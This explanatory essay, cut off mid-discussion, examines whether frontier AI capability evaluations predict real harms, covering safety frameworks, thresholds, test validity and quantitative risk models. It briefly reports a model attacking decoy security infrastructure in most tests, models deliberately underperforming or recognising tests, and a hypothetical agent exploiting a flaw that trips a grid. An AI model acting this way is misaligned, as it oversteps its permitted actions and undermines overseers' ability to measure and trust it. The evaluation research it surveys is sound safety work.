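# When a model capability evaluation predicts the wrong harm

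## How a test score comes to stand for a harm

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to serious harm, such as finding unknown flaws in software or coaching a beginner through growing a virus. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests before releasing a model, and sometimes during training. They classify each result by type of harm, putting skill at laboratory troubleshooting under biological weapons and skill at breaking into computers under cyberattacks.

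Many of these companies have published a safety framework, a document that sets out which capabilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks of twelve developers. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research centre.

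A product's release usually depends on the result. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sets out its rules in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Every model the framework covers goes through a set of automated tests. The scores go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, meaning a level of measured capability at which OpenAI has committed to extra safeguards. Safeguards are measures that stop or limit harmful use, such as trained refusals, classifiers that screen conversations, and account bans. The panel makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

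Accounts differ on who does this work inside OpenAI. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, along with OpenAI's reply that the team remains. Outside groups also test models. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks before its release and delivered its final report four days before, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Its most consequential finding was about safeguards. With one layer of filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all.

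### Capability and propensity

In *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023), Toby Shevlane and colleagues distinguished two kinds of evaluation that developers need. "Dangerous capability evaluations" measure what a model can do, and "alignment evaluations" measure whether it tends to use those abilities harmfully. Researchers now call this tendency propensity.

A model can be more capable of causing harm than its predecessor and still behave better, at least under test conditions. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a much better hacker than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes giving both models very hard cybersecurity tasks with a decoy nearby, a piece of surrounding security infrastructure that a model could attack instead of solving its task. Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked the decoy in 56% of tests, while Astra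 never did.

Developers design capability tests to exclude propensity. OpenAI runs them on a version of the model that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with the best supporting software available, to approximate what a determined attacker could extract. A high score therefore does not show how often the released model would do the same thing unprompted. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model, covers capability and propensity tests in separate chapters. OpenAI's framework defines its thresholds by capability, although with Astra the company added an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

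### From a harm to a threshold

Cybersecurity offers the best-documented example of the whole chain, because Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its highest level of concern.

The reasoning starts from a harm. OpenAI counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Its worst case in the cyber category is a lone actor breaking into military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI's own infrastructure.

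The next step is a threat model, which describes who would cause the harm, by what steps, and where the AI would help. OpenAI used two for Astra. In the first, malicious users get the model to develop exploits (programs that use a software flaw to break into a system) or to carry out entire attacks. In the second, a misaligned model takes harmful actions on its own initiative.

The threat model identifies a bottleneck, a skill whose scarcity limits the number of attacks. Here it is the ability to find a "zero-day", a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about, and build a working exploit for it. OpenAI regards attacks that use new zero-days as generally the most serious because they are unpredictable and scarce. If a model makes this skill easy to obtain, such attacks might no longer be scarce.

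Someone then has to turn the bottleneck into a task that a model can pass or fail. ExploitBench tests whether a model can write exploits for flaws that are already public, and Astra scored 100%. OpenAI built a fresh version because the answers might have leaked into the training data. The new version used 20 more recently disclosed high-severity flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra far outperformed Sol on these, and also discovered and used two zero-days that were not part of the test. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built a chain of exploits that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a web file. In the operating system, it got from an ordinary user's account to full control.

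OpenAI compared these results with the wording of its "Critical" threshold for cyber. A model meets the threshold if it can find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. On September 1, 2026, the company announced that Astra met the threshold.

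In response to the finding, OpenAI delayed Astra's release and parts of its development, limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first, and added monitoring that can halt unauthorised activity. It also trained the model to refuse more firmly. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI released Astra on September 3.

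The score begins to stand for the harm at the threshold. Before that point, all the evidence is about software: twenty flaws in one engine, a browser, an operating system. After it, the discussion is about catastrophe and how to prevent it. This step depends on two inferences. The first generalises from the systems the testers tried to "many" critical systems, and the expert assessments support it to a fair degree. The second goes from the skill to the damage, and no test described here examines it. A criminal group would have to choose Astra over other tools, get past the refusals, pick a target whose failure would kill people or do billions in damage, and finish before the defenders caught up. Risk modellers try to quantify such steps. In a framework, the developer settles them in advance, as part of the argument for having the threshold, and nobody has to reconsider them when a model crosses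 it. This makes decisions quick, but it also means that a mistake in the threat model would carry over to every later score.

Biology evaluations make similar substitutions. OpenAI tests for sensitive information across five stages of making a biological weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Many of the tests cover ordinary laboratory competence. Those listed in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a life sciences model, include questions on laboratory protocols and virology troubleshooting. OpenAI puts chemical weapons in the same category, but it prioritizes biological tests and treats their results as indicators for both. Some newer tests are even less direct. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of an exploratory test in which a model invents prediction methods for computational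 biology. OpenAI calls it "a useful proxy" for open-ended scientific creativity, which "could be a gateway" to threatening research.

### What the developers track

A tracked category is a type of capability that a developer's framework commits it to test. OpenAI has three:

- biological and chemical capabilities
- cybersecurity capabilities
- AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research, including research on the model itself

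Each risk category in OpenAI's framework has two thresholds. At "High", a model significantly increases a risk that already exists, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before release. At "Critical", a model creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. The High threshold in biology is based on uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with the tools available in 2021. A model reaches this threshold if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known biological or chemical threat.

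A risk must meet five criteria to enter the list. It must be plausible, which means someone can trace a causal path from the capability to a severe harm. It must also be measurable. The harm must be severe, as OpenAI defines it, and net new, so that nobody could cause it on the same scale, or at the same cost, with the tools of 2021. Finally, it must be instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel the damage at once or can no longer prevent it.

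A harm can be very likely and still fail these criteria because it builds up slowly, kills hundreds, or is something nobody knows how to test for. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list in 2025, saying it did not fit the criteria. OpenAI also studies five further areas as "research categories", without full thresholds: long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests), autonomous replication, the undermining of safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. The list was never meant to forecast the most common harms from AI, but testers' time and the strictest safeguards go mainly to what is on it.

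OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still used the three categories. They are likely to change, since OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise the framework.

Two other large developers set different thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 2026) has four, none of them for cyberattacks. The main thresholds in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) are "Critical Capability Levels", each the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by one of the main foreseeable paths. Version 3.1 added a lower tier of "Tracked Capability Levels" for less extreme risks.

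| Area | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Two thresholds, for known and for novel weapons | Covered |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category | No threshold | Covered |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | No threshold | Covered |
| Automated AI research | Tracked | Threshold | Covered |
| Manipulation of people | Not tracked | No threshold | Covered |
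| Misaligned models | Research categories | Threshold | Covered |

All three companies agree on biology and automated AI research. A model could reach a critical level for manipulation at Google DeepMind, but the other two have no threshold for it. Because the companies' technology is so similar, these differences look more like judgements about priorities than disagreements about measurement.

### How much the developers claim

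In these frameworks, developers stop short of predicting that a model above the threshold will cause the harm in question. OpenAI's strongest statement is in its second criterion, which requires tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm", rather than the harm itself. OpenAI also wants its tests to have high precision and high recall (few false alarms and few omissions) in detecting whether a model has reached a threshold, not whether harm will follow. Even for that limited purpose, the company describes its automated tests as proxies and treats any single result as a lower bound on what people may get out of the model later.

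Google DeepMind writes that models at its critical levels "may pose heightened risk of severe harm" if nobody takes countermeasures. Its boldest prediction is that a model below all of these levels "should not possess the capabilities required to substantially contribute" to the scenarios of concern, so it considers such a model an acceptable risk. A severe harm in one of the listed areas, with substantial help from a model below every level, would be evidence against that prediction. The company concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

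Anthropic commits itself to the least, writing that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. In October 2024 it had already replaced prespecified tests with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from the threshold, because it thought predefined tests may miss emerging risks or be too cautious.

In practice, developers often match capability to harm as a precaution. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. It did not conclude that Astra was at that level until more than three weeks later, but the possibility was enough for it to tighten security and pause any internal work on Astra that fell short of the new requirements. When a company takes precautions against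 a risk it cannot rule out, years without harm do not show that the precautions were a mistake.

Some thresholds are closer to conventions. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had one for autonomous replication, the ability of a model to copy itself and keep itself running. A year later Anthropic demoted it to a checkpoint, explaining that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It had come to believe that the capability, at the level it first chose, did not call for the stronger safeguards. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April and July 2026, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". One way for models to meet it is to replace the company's whole research staff at no more than five times the cost, though a limit of three or ten times would also be reasonable.

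It is therefore fair to hold developers only to a conditional claim, that this capability makes this kind of harm more likely if there are no safeguards. Predictive validity, which is how well a test score forecasts the later outcome it is used to forecast, is a more demanding standard. It is still worth applying because the way developers assign capabilities to harms decides which harms get thresholds, and a wrong assignment can put safeguards in the wrong places even when the original claim was modest.

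### Four possible outcomes

Suppose a developer flags a new model because it can find unknown software flaws, and the threat model describes criminals who attack power companies. Four things can happen.

A *hit* means that the flagged harm occurs by roughly the route the threat model described. For example, a criminal gang uses the model to find a flaw in a power company's control software and blacks out a city.

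In a *different route*, the flagged capability contributes to harm through another actor or mechanism. For example, the power company's own maintenance agent, which runs on the model, might exploit the flaw to finish a repair job, tripping the grid in the process.

A *miss* is a harm that no release-deciding evaluation pointed to. For example, a model persuades patients to stop taking their heart medication, and the developer had tested nothing related to medical advice before approving the release. Developers also run exploratory tests whose results don't commit them to any action, and a harm that only those tests pointed to is still a miss.

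A *non-arrival* is a flagged harm that nobody has publicly documented so far. Suppose five years pass without a known case in which the model helped anyone attack a power company. The lack of a public case doesn't show whether the threat model was wrong, the safeguards worked, the criminals are slow, or an attack took place and the victim kept quiet about it.

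## What has to hold for a capability to predict a harm

A hit takes more than a capable AI model. In the example of the gang that blacks out a city through a power company's software, a developer who had flagged the model for its hacking scores would have predicted the harm correctly, but only because six conditions held:

1. The test measured hacking skill. A high score can also come from answers that leaked into the training data, or from a scoring rule that a model can satisfy without the skill.
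2. The skill carried over to real software. Test exercises tend to be tidy, with one flaw to find and a clear signal of success. A power company's network is often old, badly documented and full of equipment that behaves oddly.
3. The gang could draw the skill out of the model. It had to get past the refusals and give the model suitable tools, which takes some expertise.
4. Somebody wanted to do this. Most criminals want money, and a blackout earns them none unless they can turn it into extortion.
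5. The other steps of the attack succeeded. Besides finding the flaw, the gang had to get into the network, reach the control systems and know which commands would trip the grid.
6. The defences failed. The company had not patched the flaw, and its engineers could not quickly restore power by hand.

A capability test provides good evidence about whether a model has a skill, but weaker evidence about whether the skill transfers or outsiders can elicit it. It provides no evidence about attackers' motives and equipment, or about defenders. Accidents require fewer conditions than attacks. The company's own maintenance agent could trip the grid without anyone wanting a blackout, so a developer can be wrong about the threat from the gang and still be right that the capability was dangerous.

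### Whether the score means what it seems to mean

Researchers who study tests distinguish several kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether a score reflects the trait the test is named for. External validity is whether a result holds outside the test setting. Predictive validity is whether a score predicts later outcomes.

Construct validity can fail because of scoring alone. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) audits four benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) that claim to measure the safety of AI agents. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads 571 records of agents at work and judges whether each is unsafe. The main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" flags every unsafe record, is right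 52.7% of the time, and gets an F1 of 0.690. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with usable results, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

AgentHarm, another of the four, has a subtler problem. It gives agents harmful tasks, and the audit calculates the safety score as one minus the share of the task that the agent completes. A model too weak to finish the task therefore gets the same credit as one that refuses, so the score mixes up capability and propensity. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the best AgentHarm score of 18 models and the worst score for recognising harmless records in R-Judge. Three of the benchmarks ranked those 18 models differently, so a company choosing a model by its "agent safety" score would choose differently depending on the benchmark. This doesn't show that any of the benchmarks is faulty, because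 they test different behaviours. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once, so the exact rankings deserve little weight, but the flaw in F1 is arithmetic and doesn't depend on them.

Biology offers an example of weak external validity. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that non-experts with an AI model had much better odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus than people with only the internet. But it also reports that a laboratory trial found no significant effect of AI on completing the work.

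If hacking scores have predictive validity, a rise in scores should be followed by a rise in AI-assisted break-ins of roughly the size forecast. Checking this directly takes years. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose an intermediate check for dangerous tasks. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use harmless stand-in tasks. Before drawing conclusions from a stand-in, they should show that performance on it predicts performance on similar tasks, for instance by explaining more than a quarter of the variation (an R² above 0.25). This would be an improvement, but a stand-in could pass and still leave almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained. The check also doesn't test whether performance on any of these tasks predicts harm.

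All of this assumes that someone thought to test for the harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 of them, or 81%, test only for known risks that their designers defined in advance. Another 33 look for new examples of risks that researchers already anticipate, and only two look for behaviour that nobody expected. Many of the 210 concern bias, toxic language or refusals, so the 81% does not measure dangerous-capability evaluations. But each of the developers' tests also starts from a listed threat, so they are likely to miss a harm that is not on the list. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

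The review also found that 79% of the benchmarks rely on pass-or-fail rates, which leave out how bad each failure would be. Even a graded score may not be proportional to harm. Yu and colleagues give the example of a toxicity score that falls from 0.48 to 0.23. Nobody has established that this halves the harm to users, or that doubling a hacking score doubles the harm.

### A test gives a minimum

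A model that breaks into a test system has shown that it can, but a failure may only mean that the tester used the model badly. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue from this that evaluations can put a lower bound on a model's capabilities but never an upper bound. There is no principled way to tell whether a tester has drawn out a model's full capabilities.

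The main example is GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, it initially exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, which are bugs that let a program write outside its allotted memory. A project called Naptime then gave the model better scaffolding, meaning the tools and instructions around it. With that scaffolding, the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

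The argument matters most for claims of safety. Google DeepMind predicts that a model below all its critical levels should lack the capabilities for a severe harm. That prediction needs an upper bound on capability, which Barnett and Thiergart say nobody can supply. A finding like OpenAI's for Astra needs only a lower bound, since the model had already built the exploits.

Barnett and Thiergart allow one exception in principle. To rule out misuse, testers only have to find everything an attacker could get the model to do, so it is enough to be better at this than the attackers. Testers can probably outdo amateurs, especially with a version of the model that doesn't refuse. They may not outdo a government's hackers, and if the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) leak, attackers can work with them too. The exception does not extend to a misaligned model acting on its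 own, which might use abilities that no tester found, or do badly on purpose when it recognises a test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to tell tests from real use.

Forecasts about future models are even less reliable. Developers often look for a precursor, a milder ability that should appear before the dangerous one and give them time to prepare. This approach fails if the dangerous ability emerges before the next round of tests, or if a single advance produces both abilities at once.

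GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 100% dates from a time when testers often gave models few tools. Another jump that large seems less likely now, because developers test with strong scaffolding and almost no refusals, and Barnett and Thiergart thought that later models might depend less on scaffolding. This doesn't change the argument that a test result is only a lower bound on a model's skill. But that bound doesn't tell us how much harm to expect at a minimum. A model can be far more skilled than its tests showed and still hurt nobody if would-be attackers were held back by something other than a lack of skill.

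### What the attacker already has

Different attackers lack different things. In a CSIS explainer, Carter Musheno, an intern at the think tank, uses gates and ladders to describe this. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The actor's ladder is the resources they already have, such as money, expertise, materials, staff and access, and AI can add rungs to it. The height of a gate represents how hard the harm is to achieve, not how severe it would be.

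A model that can explain uranium enrichment in detail gives a person working alone a little help, but that person is still far from enriching uranium because they have no centrifuges and no uranium. For a state with a civilian nuclear industry, the same advice might supply the last thing it was missing. The model's test score would be the same in both cases.

CSIS recommends that an evaluation specify the outcome, the actor and the bottleneck that the model weakens. It also recommends stating how much faster, larger or easier to hide the attack becomes, which human and physical obstacles remain, and whether defenders gain from the same ability. OpenAI's High threshold in biology does some of this by specifying the actor, a person with basic technical training. The main test in its Critical threshold for cyber describes only what the model can do to hardened systems.

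For most attacks, every step is necessary, so a person who fails at one fails altogether. Better advice can't make up for missing uranium, for example. The ladder is a helpful picture, but it wrongly suggests that every added rung brings an attack closer. Multiplying the chances of success at each step represents the risk better.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose an attack has several necessary steps. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the chances of the steps:

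P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Here p₁ is the chance of completing the first step, and each later p is the chance of completing its step once the earlier ones have succeeded. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) bases its risk estimates on this formula. It multiplies the result by the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, and the damage from each success to get the expected damage per year.

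If an attack has five steps, all of which must succeed, and each has a 50% chance, the attack succeeds 3.1% of the time. If an AI model raises one step to 90%, the attack succeeds 5.6% of the time, or 1.8 times as often. If one of the other four steps instead succeeds only 1% of the time, the AI still makes the attack 1.8 times as likely to succeed, but the chance rises only from 0.06% to 0.11%.

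| Other four steps | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 50% | 3.1% | 5.6% | 1.8 | 25 |
| Three at 50%, one at 1% | 0.06% | 0.11% | 1.8 | 0.5 |

A perfect test of the step that AI improves would give the same result in both rows. It would determine the ratio, but the number of harms could still vary by a factor of fifty. Even the last column depends on how many attempts criminals make.

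Uplift has the same limitation when researchers express it as a ratio. Vaccaro and colleagues define it as what people achieve with the AI divided by what they achieve without it. If novices never manage a task alone but sometimes manage it with help, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a sign that the model has made something newly possible. That is a sensible reason for alarm about the task, but if the task is one step of an attack and another step remains out of reach, the expected number of attacks is still close to zero.

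The formula also shows which steps are worth testing. Perfecting a step that already succeeds half the time can at most double the attack's success rate, while perfecting one that succeeds 1% of the time could in principle raise it a hundredfold. Murray and colleagues leave out AI's effect on cyberattack steps that already succeed more than 85% of the time, since perfecting such a step would add less than a fifth to the attack's success rate. How much a developer learns about the harm therefore depends on correctly identifying the bottleneck, and even careful testing of the wrong step can reveal little.

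### When the multiplication goes wrong

Steps often depend on each other. Suppose half of all gangs have the skill to complete all five steps and the other half can complete none. Someone who studied each step separately would find a 50% success rate for each and multiply the rates to get 3.1%, even though half the attacks succeed. The formula gives the right answer only if each probability assumes the earlier steps succeeded, as the definition above requires. Here, that means 50% for the first step and 100% for the rest. Tests of separate skills do not measure these probabilities.

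AI may also help with several steps. If it raises the success rate of each of the five from 50% to 90%, the attack succeeds 59% of the time, about 19 times as often as before. A tester who measured only one step would report a 1.8-fold increase. General-purpose models are quite likely to help with several steps, because the same model can write the phishing email, the malware and the ransom note. AI could also draw in new attackers. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more people would probably try an attack if it were more likely to work, and that their method does not account for this.

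New routes are harder to handle. If AI opens up a second, independent route to the same end with a 20% chance of success, an attacker who tries both succeeds 22.5% of the time, up from 3.1%, even though the original route is unchanged. Risk modellers can add a term for routes they have not thought of, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity and chose mostly scenarios that resemble past attacks. They argue that wholly new kinds of attack are a small part of the risk over the next twelve months. This seems reasonable for ordinary cybercrime, but less so for the outcomes called "different route" and "miss", which consist largely of things the forecaster left out.

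These omissions make the risk look too small, while ignoring safeguards or assuming that defenders won't adapt makes it look too large. So nobody can assume the result is too high or too low without checking what went into it.

### Turning scores into risk estimates

Quantitative risk modelling tries to estimate every term in the formula. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has developed the most detailed version for cyberattacks. Its researchers choose a type of attack, divide it into steps, and estimate from past cases how often each step succeeds without AI. Then they assign a benchmark to each step and ask experts how the success rate would change if attackers had a model that could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a certain difficulty. Finally, a computer draws random values from the experts' ranges thousands of times to produce a distribution of total damage. GovAI's *Dual-Use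 AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* describes a simpler model for biology, which also uses historical cases and expert judgement.

The pilot study *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the key step on a small scale. It describes a hypothetical criminal group that sends targeted phishing emails to a large American company, installs malware, and steals data or demands a ransom. The scenario has six components, and the study examines one of them, developing and deploying the malware. Professional forecasters had put the chance of success without AI at 25%.

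The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player has to break into a purpose-built system. The difficulty of each exercise is the time the fastest human team took to solve it. The experts looked at five exercises, with times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they estimated the group's chance of success if that was the hardest exercise its AI model could reliably solve. They were to assume the group had full access to the model, so refusals and other safeguards did not apply.

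The experts' estimates implied a 30–35% chance of success with the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and a 40–65% chance with a model that could solve the hardest exercises. If nothing else changed, the group would complete 1.2 to 1.4 times as many attacks as before with the models of the time, and 1.6 to 2.6 times as many with the more capable model. The higher range probably applies now, since the browser exploits that Astra built in 2026 look harder than any of the five exercises. The pilot did not quantify the other components, so it too gives only the ratio of attacks, not their number.

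Even the ratio rests on very few people. Seven experts answered all the questions, and the researchers discarded answers from two who had misunderstood. The experts worked in two groups, which came to different views after reading the same material. For an exercise that took the fastest human team 42 minutes, the final raw estimates were between 35% and 45% in one group and 27% or 28% in the other. The first group thought that many criminals have limited technical skills and would gain a lot from a model that could solve such problems. The second thought that a good puzzle solver would add little, because these exercises are isolated puzzles and real malware development means handling many connected problems at once.

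This disagreement is about external validity, or whether benchmark results hold outside the benchmark, so a higher score could not settle it. Murray and colleagues call this problem the "inference gap" and conclude that building more capture-the-flag exercises will not help.

### Where the guess ends up

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) covers nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. It found that the AI models of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven. Human experts estimated AI's effect for only one kind, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, make the estimates while playing five invented security experts.

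Humans and simulated experts gave probabilities within 6% of each other, on average, for the individual steps of the one kind of attack they both judged. They disagreed about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage from each attack. The humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were much higher, in some cases by more than a factor of ten, which is more uncertainty than the benchmark could remove.

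Some of the results look like artifacts of the method. In two kinds of attack, the AI models of the time appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts thought clumsy tools might hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which pulled the averages down. The biggest increase in risk was for phishing by amateurs, which depends on deceiving people. The study had no benchmark for deception, so its phishing estimates are based on scores for breaking into software. Murray and colleagues acknowledge such weaknesses and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

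They also state that the central difficulty is the lack of verifiable data connecting a benchmark score to a change in any of the quantities in the formula, so experts have to supply the connection. A safety framework guesses in advance how skill leads to damage. For now, quantitative risk modelling mostly replaces that guess with a few dozen expert estimates, and the final figure can make them look more solid than they are. Errors in the scores would also carry through to the results. If testers have failed to draw out a model's full capability, every estimate based on those scores is too low, and adding more scenarios does not correct it.

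The checks so far mostly concern consistency. In one, the researchers altered three of the twelve baseline figures that an expert was reviewing, and the expert objected to all three. That is mildly reassuring about the baselines, where past cases offer some guidance, but it does not show that anyone can judge what a capture-the-flag score means for a ransomware gang. Agreement between two methods does not show this either, because both can be wrong.

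Moving the guess is still useful. The pilot traced a vague dispute about AI and cybercrime to whether skill at isolated puzzles helps with messy work, which researchers can investigate with experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest running trials in which people attempt tasks with and without AI, then fitting a statistical model that predicts the measured uplift from benchmark scores. Data would then replace some of the experts' judgement. But such trials take months, models change faster than that, and nobody can run a realistic trial on state espionage. Experts would also still have to judge the number of attackers and the strength of the defences.

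Numerical predictions are also easier to prove wrong than a threshold that refers to "heightened risk". If a risk model predicts ten times the damage and the yearly totals do not move, the model needs revision. One SaferAI risk model predicts that the number of double-extortion attacks per criminal group will rise substantially once AI models can solve all of BountyBench, a benchmark built from 40 real software flaws. In these attacks, criminals both steal and encrypt a victim's data. The rise should be large enough for security companies to see. Attributing it to AI would be difficult because AI models keep improving while the attack figures change, but later evidence could at least contradict the prediction.

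## Controlled trials of AI help in biology

Developers track what AI models can do in biology mainly because a model might help someone without training make a dangerous pathogen. To test this prediction, researchers have measured how well models answer questions about laboratory work, how much better novices answer such questions with a model's help, and whether novices with a model get further in the laboratory than novices without one.

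The stronger studies are controlled trials. Some participants get AI as well as the internet, a control group gets the internet alone, and the difference in their performance is the uplift. These trials can show whether a model's skill carries over from tests to real work, and whether outsiders can get the model to use it. But no AI-assisted biological attack is publicly known, so nobody can check the results against actual harm.

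### What high scores seemed to mean

Much of the concern goes back to the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical problems in virology experiments. Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker must pick all the true ones. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions from their own specialties (METR, 2026). In a RAND report, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) write that the best models match or beat experts at virology troubleshooting, and that such scores have led to stronger protections for some models.

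The case for those protections is that expert advice used to be scarce, and a model that gives it to anyone with a computer might let a novice do what once took years of training. While models scored below experts, companies could point to the gap as a reason to think the risk was low. They could no longer do so once models overtook the experts, but that didn't show that the risk was high. A question-and-answer test measures only the quality of the advice. A novice also has to notice that an experiment is going wrong, describe the problem, recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one.

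Making a question slightly more realistic can lower a model's score. Lee and colleagues asked seven models to choose specialised software for biological research. Many scored around 80% when asked only which tool performs a given function. All seven did worse when the question described a realistic research scenario, and refusals did not account for the whole drop.

The first trials with people tested written plans and answers rather than laboratory work. In 2024 RAND had 36 people plan a biological attack with or without AI, and found no significant difference in the quality of the plans. OpenAI ran a similar trial that year with 50 PhD-level biologists and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic's trials in 2025 found notable uplift in novices'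 plans for acquiring a bioweapon, which contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. The change in results may reflect improving models, but the trials also differed in their tasks, participants and scoring. Some early trials had only eight to ten participants, and graders can't be sure from a written plan whether it would work.

### Novices at a computer

Two larger studies appeared in 2026. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that answers biology questions well helps its users do the same. Most of the team came from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI models. The team used eight test sets, all on a computer, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest task. Participants with AI could consult several models, including o3, Google's Gemini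 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

The study had two cohorts. Ten people from mostly non-scientific backgrounds, such as English and film, worked through the written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between tasks with AI and tasks without it, which largely removes differences in ability between the AI and non-AI groups. The other 47 people had backgrounds in science or engineering and could program. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to work with or without AI, usually on a single long task.

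Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it, and participants with AI did better on seven of the eight test sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI averaged 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without AI and 22.2% for experts. Novices had up to an hour and a half per question while experts had 15 to 30 minutes, which favors the novices in the comparison with experts but does not affect the comparison between the two groups of novices.

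The models often scored higher alone than novices did with AI help. On a test of basic molecular biology techniques, novices with AI scored 25.3% and a model alone scored 49.2%. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills, the scores were 42.2% and 60.5%. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many fields, where novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. This exception deserves little weight because a few participants had found some of that test's questions online.

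Zhang and colleagues write that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate overall, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is almost certainly an odds ratio, because accuracies of 17% and 5% differ by a factor of only about 3.4, and they label the interval as an odds ratio in their results section.

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. At 5% accuracy, the odds are 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 0.053. At 18%, they are 0.18 ÷ 0.82, or 0.22, about 4.16 times as high. An accuracy just under 18% fits the description "over 17%". If accuracy itself had risen 4.16-fold, it would have reached 21%.

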